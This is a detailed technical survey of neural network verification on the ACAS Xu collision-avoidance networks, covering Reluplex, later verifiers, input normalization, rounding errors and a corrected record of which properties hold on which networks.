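Software can do this translation automatically. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that takes a property in readable form and translates it for several verifiers. Bobot (2024), in *[NN_prover] Can convert to ONNX output terms*, a revision of the program's code, includes test output showing this step for Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex. The goal of φ1, an upper limit on the COC score, becomes a query with the same number as a lower limit. Another test goal, which requires y0 ≤ y1 and y2 ≤ y3, becomes two queries, one for each way to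 fail.

It is also possible to avoid the splitting by changing the network. MathWorks adds layers after the output that compute the best score among the permitted advisories and the best among the forbidden ones, which leaves just two numbers to compare. The layers rely on the identity

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

With a = 3 and b = 5 this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and with the values swapped it gives 5 + 0 = 5. One query then replaces several, but the verifier has to handle a few more ReLUs.

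The appendix does not define whether COC counts as "minimal" when it ties with another advisory for the lowest score. CAISAR's example file for the ten properties counts a tie as minimal, so a tie would violate φ3. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying the behavior of neural networks, requires COC to score strictly lower than the rest, so a tie would not violate φ3. The simplex method as Katz and colleagues present it handles ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, so a query that should contain < contains ≤ instead. An UNSAT answer then proves slightly more than necessary, since it also excludes ties. A SAT answer could in principle rest on a tie alone, but this will rarely happen because the scores would have to be exactly equal.

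### Normalization and the odd numbers in φ1

The bounds in the appendix are in feet, radians and feet per second, but the networks do not work in those units internally. Training tends to go better when all inputs have a similar size, so the designers rescaled each one by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range:

normalized value = (original value − mean) / range.

The scores went through the same transformation. Its constants are in the header of each network file. A copy of one such file on auro.re lists them all, and *Examples*, from the documentation of DNNV, another tool for checking networks, has the same values for the inputs. The table applies the constants to φ1.

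| Quantity | Mean | Range | Bound in φ1 | Normalized bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | ≥ 55,947.691 | ≥ 0.6 |
| θ | 0 | 2π | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | 0 | 2π | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | ≥ 1,145 | ≥ 0.45 |
| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | ≤ 60 | ≤ −0.45 |
| Each score | 7.518884 | 373.94992 | ≤ 1,500 | ≤ 3.991126 |

The three input bounds come out exactly round:

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6

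(1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 495 / 1,100 = 0.45

(60 − 600) / 1,200 = −540 / 1,200 = −0.45

This explains the strange distance limit in φ1 and φ2. Whoever chose it almost certainly picked 0.6 on the normalized scale and converted it to feet afterwards. The score limit went the other way, since 1,500 is round in the original units and becomes

(1,500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 = 3.991126.

φ3 mixes the two. Its speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second both normalize to 0.3, but its distances and angles are round only in feet and radians. From φ4 on, the bounds look like choices in physical units. The conversion accounts for the form of the numbers in φ1, though not for the choice of 0.6 over, say, 0.5, or of 1,500 as the limit.

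The limit of 1,500 appears very generous. For both speeds and both angles, the "range" in the file is the largest value minus the smallest. If the same is true of the scores, the training scores spanned about 374 and the limit is about four times that span above their average, so φ1 would exclude only wildly wrong output.

Similarly, the constants for distance give a range of 60,261 feet, although the stated limits of 0 and 60,760 feet would give 60,760. The 499-foot difference suggests that the shortest distance in the training data was 499 feet. If so, φ5, which covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, lies entirely outside the training data and tests how the network extrapolates.

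With the upper limits filled in, the complete query for φ1 has ten bounds on the inputs and one on the output:

0.6 ≤ ρ ≤ 0.679858

−0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 0.5

−0.5 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.5

0.45 ≤ v_own ≤ 0.5

−0.5 ≤ v_int ≤ −0.45

y_COC ≥ 3.991126

CAISAR's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* states φ1 with the same numbers, but gives the last line as the goal, y_COC ≤ 3.991126, and leaves the negation to the program. φ1 is the only property for which the scores' normalization constants matter. The other nine compare scores with each other, and normalization keeps the scores in the same order because all five have the same mean and range.

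Anyone running the properties has to know which input scale a network file uses. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes two versions of the 45 networks in circulation. One takes feet, radians and feet per second directly, and the other, which VNN-COMP uses, takes normalized values. In the second version, an input distance of 1,500 would represent an intruder about 17,000 miles away.

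Alberti and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between a property as an expert would write it and the numbers that a verifier checks. Small errors in the translation can go unnoticed. CAISAR's example file rounds the mean distance to 19,791, which moves every distance bound by about an inch. The Vehicle tutorial makes a larger error because it calculates each range from the limits it declares for the input. It declares a minimum ownship speed of 0 instead of 100, so it divides by 1,200 instead of the network's constant of 1,100. The φ3 bound of 980 feet per second then becomes 0.275 instead of 0.3, and 0.275 corresponds to about 953 feet per second in the network's scaling. The tutorial correctly reports that φ3 fails on N(1,7), but the region it checks is different from the one in the appendix.

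Alberti and colleagues built the normalization into the network as extra operations, so that users can state the bounds in feet. They then ran the ten properties in both normalized and original units. The verifier PyRAT never gave contradictory verdicts, but the extra operations slowed it so much that it timed out on several properties it had proved in normalized form. Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9 in the original units, although all three properties hold on the networks tested. The researchers found a mismatch between the interface and Marabou itself and reported it to the developers.

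## What Reluplex found in 2017

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, and checking a property would be routine. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", extends this method to networks with ReLUs.

### How Reluplex answers a query

Simplex gives every variable a value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It starts with all values at zero, which satisfies the equations but usually leaves some variables outside their bounds. It then moves one of these back within its bounds and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. This may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex corrects next. If all variables end up within their bounds, the answer is SAT. If one is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its bounds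 to help correct it, the answer is UNSAT.

A ReLU doesn't fit this scheme because it follows one formula when its unit is active (the sum is positive) and another when it is inactive (the sum is negative). A solver could split the query into a linear problem for each case, but splitting on all 300 units gives up to 2^300 problems. Katz and colleagues also saw this growth in practice and concluded that the approach works only for very small networks.

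Reluplex delays splitting a query into cases. It represents each hidden unit by two variables: b, the sum from the previous layer, and f, the value passed to the next. They should satisfy f = max(0, b), but Reluplex lets a pair break this rule temporarily, just as simplex lets a variable stay out of bounds. Once all variables are within their bounds, it picks a broken pair and repairs it by changing b or f. It splits the query into an active case (b ≥ 0) and an inactive case (b ≤ 0) only after repairing the same pair five times. The researchers chose this threshold by experiment.

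Their example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

The output equals the input if x is zero or more, and −x if x is negative. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The steps are as follows, with the order of the adjustments slightly simplified:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
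|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

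The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the solution, and Reluplex never had to split.

A small change to the query makes a split necessary. Suppose x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the query requires an output of at least 1.5. No such input exists, but the bounds alone don't rule one out, because they let f₁ and f₂ each reach 1, for a sum of 2. The repairs can't succeed either, so Reluplex eventually splits on one of the units, say the first. If it is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0, f₂ is 0, and the output is at most 1. If it is inactive, f₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. Both cases contradict the query, so the answer is UNSAT. One split was enough because fixing the state of the first unit also fixed the state of the second.

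The same effect makes the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Reluplex keeps deriving tighter bounds for each variable from the bounds of the others, and a unit whose input sum can only be positive or only negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units settled the rest. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. For example, if it is eight splits deep and the fifth was the cause, it can undo the last three at once.

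With exact arithmetic, this procedure always reaches the correct answer eventually. But exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, so the researchers used floating-point numbers, which introduce small rounding errors. Their program measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and, if it exceeded one millionth, recalculated its equations from the original ones. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct answers and left a guarantee to future work.

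### The verdicts

Of the 171 property-network pairs, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found a counterexample for 36, and timed out on 5.

| Property | Networks checked | Holds | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| φ2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| φ3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
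| φ9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives only these totals for φ1 and φ2. It doesn't name the four networks on which φ1 timed out or the one on which φ2 holds. Faster verifiers later resolved the queries that had timed out.

The queries that finished took about ten days of computing in total. φ3 was among the easiest, at 7.8 hours for 42 networks, or 11 minutes each. φ1 took almost 110 hours for the 41 networks on which it finished, or 2.7 hours each on average. φ6 took 50 hours on a single network, more than four times the combined total for φ3 and φ4 on all their networks.

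The size of the input region explains part of the difference. A small region fixes the state of many units from the start, and the region of φ3 is tiny. φ7 covers nearly all inputs of N(1,9), and Katz and colleagues attribute its timeout to the large region and the particular network. Size doesn't explain why φ5, which has an even smaller region than φ3, took 5.4 hours on one network, about 30 times the average for φ3. φ5 requires four queries instead of one, but a large gap remains after accounting for that.

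A search can also end early if it finds a counterexample. φ1 and φ2 have the same input region and each needs one query per network, yet finding a violation of φ2 took only 39 minutes on average.

In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, Kuper uses the depth of the splits to show how much work Reluplex avoided. For φ3, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22 of the 300 units. Even exploring every combination at that depth would have meant about 4 million cases instead of 2^300. The search for φ8 went deepest, at 69 units.

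For the network on which φ2 holds, the paper reports 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second. This looks odd because the rate is below five per second in every other completed row of the results. Katz and colleagues don't comment on the difference, and the figures alone don't show whether it is a misprint or an unusual run.

### Were the violations of φ2 acceptable?

Reluplex found that COC could be the worst advisory on 35 of the 36 networks in φ2. Katz and colleagues wrote that "this was later determined to be acceptable behavior" because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, a network may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

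That explains why COC might not be the best advisory, but not why it would be the worst. If the previous advisory was weak left, a bias towards repetition lowers the score of weak left and may put it ahead of COC. A counterexample to φ2 also needs weak right, strong left and strong right to score no worse than COC, which the bias doesn't explain because none of them repeats the previous advisory.

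The table's penalty on ending an alert too early is a better explanation. It raises COC's score, which can make COC score worse than all four turns. In the φ2 region, the penalty affects only intruders within a few degrees of the ownship's nose. A counterexample there could reflect the table correctly, but one far off to the side would need another explanation. Katz and colleagues don't report where the counterexamples lie. They could have looked up all 35 in the table, or excluded the band near the nose and rerun the queries, but they report doing neither.

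If the violations are acceptable, it is unclear what φ2 was meant to require. It covers only networks for which a bias towards repeating the previous advisory works against COC, and leaves out the nine for which the bias would favor COC. φ2 may therefore have been meant to check that a network stops advising turns once the danger is remote. If so, φ2 was supposed to limit this bias, so the bias can't excuse the violations.

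φ8 explicitly permits another weak left after a weak left. A version of φ2 written the same way would require either COC or the previous advisory to have the lowest score. φ10 requires COC after a strong left, with no allowance for repeating the advisory. Reluplex proved φ10, so the bias does not always prevail at long range. The network in φ10, N(4,5), is also one of the 36 in φ2. All but one of those 36 failed, so N(4,5) very likely ranks COC first throughout one distant region and last somewhere in another.

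According to the paper's introduction, COC "will always be issued if the intruder is sufficiently far away", but Reluplex proved this only for the regions of φ6 and φ10, on one network each. At a counterexample to φ2, the intruder is more than ten miles away and COC has the highest score, so the network does not issue it.

Perhaps φ2 was a wrong guess about the table, and Reluplex exposed the mistake. That would be useful, since a counterexample can reveal an error in the property as well as in the network. But Katz and colleagues published φ2 without correcting it, and later researchers treated it as correct. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) calls the properties safety specifications and tries to repair all 34 networks that violate φ2. If the violations reflect the table, such a repair makes the networks match the table less closely.

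*DeepSafe* (2017) divided about 2.7 million labeled inputs for one ACAS Xu network into clusters and ran Reluplex on the 40 densest to look for inputs that change the network's advice. Experts on ACAS Xu also dismissed these counterexamples, judging them to be border cases of little interest. Their judgment is easier to accept than the explanation for φ2. Near the edge between two advisories, the scores are almost equal, so a small change in the input can swap them without making the advice much worse. A violation of φ2 requires COC to rank behind all four alternatives.

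### The violation of φ8

φ8 allows N(2,9) to advise only COC or another weak left when the intruder is in a certain region behind the ownship. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advises something else.

Katz and colleagues treated this as a genuine error because the network disagreed with the lookup table at that input, and the team had already seen the discrepancy in simulations. They said they would retrain the network to correct it. Other groups have continued to check the original networks, so the violation is still part of the benchmark.

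The researchers compared the network with the table for φ8, but for φ2 they cited a general tendency of the networks. Such a tendency can explain a violation, but only comparing the network with the table can show whether the network learned the behavior correctly or introduced it through an approximation error.

The φ8 result also shows that a verifier can be useful after simulations have revealed a problem. Once the network is retrained, running the same query again could show whether the error has disappeared from the whole region.

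### Other queries in the same paper

The Reluplex paper contains two further sets of queries that are easy to confuse with the ten properties.

The first is a set of eight simple queries that Katz and colleagues used to compare Reluplex with existing solvers. They numbered these φ1 to φ8, like the properties, but used a different form of the Greek letter phi. Later papers don't always keep this distinction, and *SpecRepair* uses the queries' form of the letter for the ten properties. Each query asks only whether a particular score can reach a given constant. The answer is always SAT, which doesn't indicate a fault in the networks. The queries most resemble the one for property φ1, which also compares a score with a constant, but only within a specific input region.

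The researchers ran the eight queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks with a limit of four hours:

| Solver | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 |
| Yices | 2 of 8 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 |

Reluplex took 93 seconds for one query and less than ten for each of the others. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three of the queries in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. This supports Reluplex's strategy of splitting as late as possible. The times also help distinguish the simple queries from the safety properties, since Reluplex solved the simple query φ8 in nine seconds but took 11 hours on property φ8.

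The second set tests local robustness, which requires the network to give the same advice at an input x and at every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each variable. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one network, each with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. They don't state the scale of δ, but the values make sense only for normalized inputs, where 0.1 corresponds to about 6,000 feet in distance and 36 degrees in angle.

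Three of the five points passed at every δ tested. For another, the largest safe δ lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Running time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Kuper repeated some of these tests with similar results and adds that, where a point failed, Reluplex always found a counterexample within about twenty minutes.

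Properties φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 also require the same advice throughout a region, but they specify what that advice must be. A robustness test accepts whatever the network advises at the central point, so a network that gives the same wrong advice all around that point would pass.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which limits how far the scores can change between any two nearby inputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and a search of the entire input space. They could prove it only for small networks.

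## Which properties fail on which networks: corrections and the full record

In 2017, Reluplex left five cases unresolved: φ1 on four networks and φ7 on N(1,9). It also got at least one verdict wrong, reporting a violation of φ2 on a network that satisfies the property. Later verifiers resolved the five cases and revealed the error. By 2026, the record covered 186 property-network pairs, with the property holding in 139 and failing in 47.

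### Closing the gaps with ReluVal and Neurify

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a verifier that computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if one quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3, the second minus the first lies between 1 and 3. ReluVal applies such rules layer by layer to turn a property's input ranges into ranges for the five scores. The property holds if no scores within those ranges can break it.

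The difficulty is that simple range arithmetic treats every quantity as independent of the others, so the ranges come out too wide. The paper illustrates this with a small network whose inputs are x, between 4 and 6, and y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The first unit ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so the output appears to lie between 0 and 22. But an output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in one unit and x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. ReluVal keeps the formulas for as long as it can and subtracts them:

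(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

which lies between 6 and 16. A property that limits the output to 20 is undecided after the first calculation and proved after the second.

ReluVal loses part of the formula at any ReLU whose sum could be positive or negative. If the final ranges are too wide to decide whether the property holds, it halves the range of one input and repeats the calculation on each half. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece, and a midpoint that breaks the property is a counterexample. Splitting the input region works well for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs.

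ReluVal finished φ1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, while Reluplex had run for more than five days without finishing. ReluVal took a little over two and a half hours on φ7. Wang and colleagues give running times for these properties but no verdicts. They write that ReluVal can provide formal guarantees for all the properties they tested, which can't mean that all of them hold, since φ8 was already known to fail. Their appendix also gives the wrong range for θ in φ9, listing φ10's range of 0.7 to π instead. If the program used that range too, its result for φ9 applies to a different region.

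The same group soon followed with a second verifier, Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe. Where ReluVal would lose a formula, Neurify puts a linear formula below the ReLU and another above it. For a sum z between a negative number l and a positive number u, the bounds are

u·z / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

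If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. The two bounds are only 0.5 apart, and both still depend on the inputs.

With a limit of one hour per pair, Neurify finished all of its ACAS Xu queries and reported 141 properties as safe and 37 as violated. These 178 results appear to cover the 171 original pairs and seven more from properties that the ReluVal paper had added. The Neurify paper doesn't break the totals down by property, but they fit the full record below, in which 135 of the original pairs hold and 36 fail, if six of the seven additional pairs hold and one fails.

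*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* reports individual verdicts for φ1 in a comparison of six methods on φ1 to φ4 across all 45 networks. Three of the methods, including ReluVal, proved φ1 on every network. φ1 therefore holds on the four networks where Reluplex timed out in 2017.

φ7 went the other way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it as violated, so N(1,9) does advise a strong turn somewhere despite the large vertical separation. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in less than half a second.

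### How rounding creates a false counterexample

Both 2018 papers report that Reluplex returned false counterexamples to φ2 on two safe networks, and both attribute this to rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, and a later multiplication can magnify the resulting tiny error.

Suppose a program keeps only four decimal places. At some input, a hidden unit has the value 0.00004, and the score of weak left is 1,000 times that value.

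| Quantity | Exact value | Value in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | 0.00004 | 0.0000 |
| Score of weak left | 0.04 | 0 |
| Score of COC | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Score of each other turn | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | Weak left | COC |

φ2 requires that COC not have the highest score. The real network meets this condition at the input in question, but the program sees COC on top and reports a violation. Actual verifiers keep many more digits, so each error is far smaller. However, they carry out long chains of calculations in which every step builds on the rounded results of earlier ones.

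One safeguard is outward rounding, which ReluVal and Neurify both use. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the example, the hidden unit gets the range 0.0000 to 0.0001, and weak left gets the range 0 to 0.1. That range contains both weak left's true score of 0.04 and COC's score of 0.02, so the program can't determine which score is higher and has to examine smaller pieces of the region.

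Outward rounding mainly protects proofs. The computed range always contains the true value, so a rounding error can't make the program report a violated property as proved. Counterexamples can be checked more simply, by running the network on the reported input and reading the scores. In the example, weak left would score 0.04, showing that the input does not violate the property.

Neurify would need this second check even without rounding errors, because its linear bounds allow some scores that the network can't produce. An input that breaks the property within the bounds may satisfy it on the actual network. If it does, Neurify splits another ReLU into its active and inactive cases and tries again. Re-running the network also uses floating-point numbers, so the check can still give the wrong answer when two scores are almost equal.

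The face-lattice comparison found another false counterexample from Reluplex, on N(1,7), and reported the network's output for it. COC scored −0.00 and the four turns scored between 0.18 and 0.30. COC had the lowest of the five scores, but a violation of φ2 requires it to have the highest. The gap is too large to come from a single error in the last digit. Either errors had built up over many steps or the program had some other fault. In either case, running the network once on that input would have exposed the mistake.

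### Which networks satisfy φ2 after all?

Wang and colleagues identify the two networks with false counterexamples as N(4,2) and N(5,3), and state that neither has a real counterexample. They left both out of their comparison with Reluplex and reported φ2 on the other 34. A run that MathWorks published for the 2026 release of MATLAB contradicts them by finding a violation on N(5,3). It reached no verdict on N(4,2) or N(3,3). MathWorks calls these two results timeouts, but its program stops after 150 rounds of splitting the input region, however long they take.

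The evidence from the different runs looks like this:

| Run | N(3,3) | N(4,2) | N(5,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote in the ReluVal paper, 2018 | Not mentioned | Holds | Holds |
| Reluplex, Marabou and NNV, 2020 | Undecided | Undecided | Violated |
| ReluVal, 2020 | Holds | Holds | Violated |
| Face lattices, 2020 | Holds | Holds | Violated |
| MathWorks, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Violated |
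| VNN-COMP, 2026 | Holds | Holds | Violated |

All three 2020 rows come from *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*. The most telling entry is the violation ReluVal found on N(5,3), because it contradicts ReluVal's own developers. ReluVal took almost four hours to find it, but found most other violations of φ2 in a fraction of a second. N(3,3), N(4,2) and N(5,3) accounted for 98 percent of its time on φ2. Inputs that violate φ2 on N(5,3) are evidently hard to find, so an earlier search could easily have missed them.

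The 2026 competition confirmed that φ2 fails on N(5,3), since the organizers re-ran the submitted counterexamples on the networks. Ladner and colleagues number the 186 network-property pairs without naming them, but the order can be inferred from the results. In the third and fourth blocks of 45, the violations are in seventh, eighth and ninth place, matching the networks on which φ3 and φ4 fail. The second block must therefore be φ2. In that block, the property is violated on N(5,3), which comes 39th, and holds on N(3,3) and N(4,2), which come 21st and 29th. The block's results agree with the face-lattice verdicts on all 45 networks.

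Five verifiers in the 2026 competition proved φ2 on N(3,3), and six proved it on N(4,2). A different technique, the face-lattice method, also proved φ2 on both networks. It cuts the input region into pieces on which the network is linear, calculates the scores each piece can produce, and checks whether any of those scores violate the property. It found no violations in the 341,409 pieces for N(3,3) or the 484,417 pieces for N(4,2).

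*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) also analyzes N(3,3) exactly, computing 341,669 output sets, and reaches the same verdict. The paper lists N(3,3) as "False" in its faster approximate mode, like the networks that violate φ2. That mode encloses all possible scores in one larger set, so "False" can simply mean that the set was too large for a proof.

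N(3,3) and N(4,2) therefore satisfy φ2, but N(5,3) does not. MathWorks's two undecided cases are now proved, which changes its totals from 137 proved, 47 violated and 2 undecided to 139 proved and 47 violated.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported 35 violations of φ2 and one proof on the 36 networks they checked, but φ2 is violated on 34 of them and holds on two, N(3,3) and N(4,2). If the reported proof was right, it was on one of those two, and Reluplex wrongly reported a violation on the other. The proof was probably on N(3,3), since Wang and colleagues kept that network but dropped N(4,2) because of a false counterexample.

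It is unclear why Wang and colleagues also dropped N(5,3). Reluplex may have returned a false counterexample for this network, which has real ones elsewhere. They may then have run the network on that input, seen no violation, and concluded that the network was safe. But a false counterexample doesn't rule out real ones in the rest of the region. This explanation is a guess, because neither group published the inputs.

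The one proof from 2017 has an oddly short running time, 463 seconds for 88,388 splits. At Reluplex's usual rate, that many splits would take about five hours or more, and in 2020 Reluplex could not prove φ2 on either N(3,3) or N(4,2) within five hours. A misprint is the most likely explanation.

The ReluVal paper tests φ2 on 34 networks, and φ2 fails on 34 of the original 36, but these are different sets, since the first includes N(3,3) and the second includes N(5,3). The face-lattice paper's detailed results list φ2 as proved by ReluVal on N(1,5), which is probably a copying error. The other five methods all found a violation there, and the paper's totals for ReluVal are consistent only if ReluVal did too. The running time printed for N(1,5) is also identical to the one for N(1,8).

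### The record for all 186 pairs

φ2 accounts for 39 of the 47 violations. The grid shows its verdict on every network, with the previous advisory in the rows and τ in the columns.

| Previous advisory | 0 s | 1 s | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 80 s | 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC (x = 1) | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Weak left (x = 2) | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
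| Weak right (x = 3) | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Strong left (x = 4) | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Strong right (x = 5) | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The other nine properties are much less mixed:

| Property | Networks tested | Holds | Fails | Networks on which it fails |
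|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | None |
| φ3 | 45 | 42 | 3 | N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ4 | 45 | 42 | 3 | N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ5 | N(1,1) | 1 | 0 | None |
| φ6 | N(1,1) | 1 | 0 | None |
| φ7 | N(1,9) | 0 | 1 | N(1,9) |
| φ8 | N(2,9) | 0 | 1 | N(2,9) |
| φ9 | N(3,3) | 1 | 0 | None |
| φ10 | N(4,5) | 1 | 0 | None |

Of the 45 networks, only N(1,1), N(3,3) and N(4,2) pass every property tested on them. N(1,1) passes the most, with six. N(1,9) has the worst record, violating φ3, φ4 and φ7, although it is one of the few that satisfy φ2.

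MathWorks's verdicts match the competition's on all 184 pairs that MathWorks decided. Its guide lists the intruder's speed in φ4 as 0 to 400 feet per second, while Katz and colleagues specify 700 to 800. Either the guide contains a misprint or the verdicts happen to be the same for both ranges.

### Why φ2 fails even when the previous advisory was COC

Neither the bias towards repeating the previous advisory nor the table's penalty on COC explains why φ2 fails on N(1,2) to N(1,6). Both work against COC only when the previous advisory was a turn, and for these networks it was COC.

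The geometry of the region may also explain why φ2 fails at τ = 1 to 40 seconds and holds at 60, 80 and 100. An ownship flying straight towards the slow intruder reaches it in 44 to 56 seconds. If the altitudes conflict within 40 seconds, the two aircraft are on a collision course, and every turn might reasonably score better than COC. If vertical separation lasts for 60 seconds or more, the ownship has passed the intruder before that separation is lost, and COC is a sensible choice.

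The exception is N(1,1), where φ2 holds even though the aircraft have no vertical separation. The explanation therefore fits eight of the nine networks, and approximation errors may still play a part. When the previous advisory was a turn, φ2 also fails at 60 seconds and above, which is consistent with the penalty.

Knowing where the counterexamples lie would help to decide between these explanations. The face-lattice method can calculate every input that violates a property, and the paper does this for φ2 on N(1,2). The violating inputs form a union of 104 polytopes (shapes with flat sides), while the whole region consists of 45,606 linear pieces. If each polytope lies within one piece, as the method implies, about 0.2 percent of the pieces contain a violation. The share of encounters that violate φ2 may differ, because the pieces vary in size.

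### How reliable are the verdicts?

The 139 proofs depend on the verifiers being correct, and some verifiers still make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, nnenum wrongly reported that φ2 holds on N(1,5). Agate, an early prototype, wrongly reported that the property holds for 46 of the 47 violated pairs. ACT made the opposite mistake and reported violations of φ5, φ9 and φ10, which other verifiers proved to hold.

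However, five verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum) each proved all 139 pairs. The first three also found all 47 violations and made no errors on this benchmark. Agreement on this scale makes a wrong verdict unlikely, but Ladner and colleagues point out that verifiers work with floating-point numbers, so programs that agree may still share a weakness.

### From 171 pairs to 186

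Extending φ2, φ3 and φ4 to all 45 networks raised the number of property-network pairs from 171 to 186, the total given in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*.

| Property | Pairs in 2017 | Pairs now | Added | Violations among the added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| φ2 | 36 | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| φ3 | 42 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| φ4 | 42 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
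| φ5 to φ10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 171 | 186 | 15 | 11 |

All 15 additional pairs involve networks whose previous advisory was COC. Eleven of these pairs (73 percent) fail, compared with 36 of the original 171 (21 percent).

The original 171 pairs can now be compared with the results of 2017:

| Verdict on the original 171 pairs | Reluplex, 2017 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 130 | 135 |
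| Violated | 36 | 36 |
| Undecided | 5 | 0 |

The number of violations is the same only by coincidence, because the list gained φ7 on N(1,9) and lost one false violation of φ2, probably the one on N(4,2). The five extra proofs are the four that were missing for φ1 and the corrected result for φ2.

The total of 47 violations is a poor measure of how many mistakes the networks make, because 45 of them are violations of φ2, φ3 and φ4, where the networks may be copying the table correctly.

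## How verifier papers adopted and altered the set, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tested new verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks. They rarely ran exactly the 171 property-network pairs that Katz and colleagues had specified. Some dropped pairs, some added networks or whole properties, and one group reported 188 queries without explaining the number. Two papers that both report results on "the ACAS Xu properties" may therefore have tested different sets of pairs.

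### Why other groups chose these networks

Katz and colleagues put their program online together with the networks and the code for their experiments, but few verifiers could read files made for another. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, had to write a converter before they could compare Reluplex with Planet, another early verifier. In 2019, the developers of Marabou compared it with Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet on three families of benchmarks. They ran all four verifiers only on ACAS Xu, because technical difficulties kept them from running ReluVal on the other two families.

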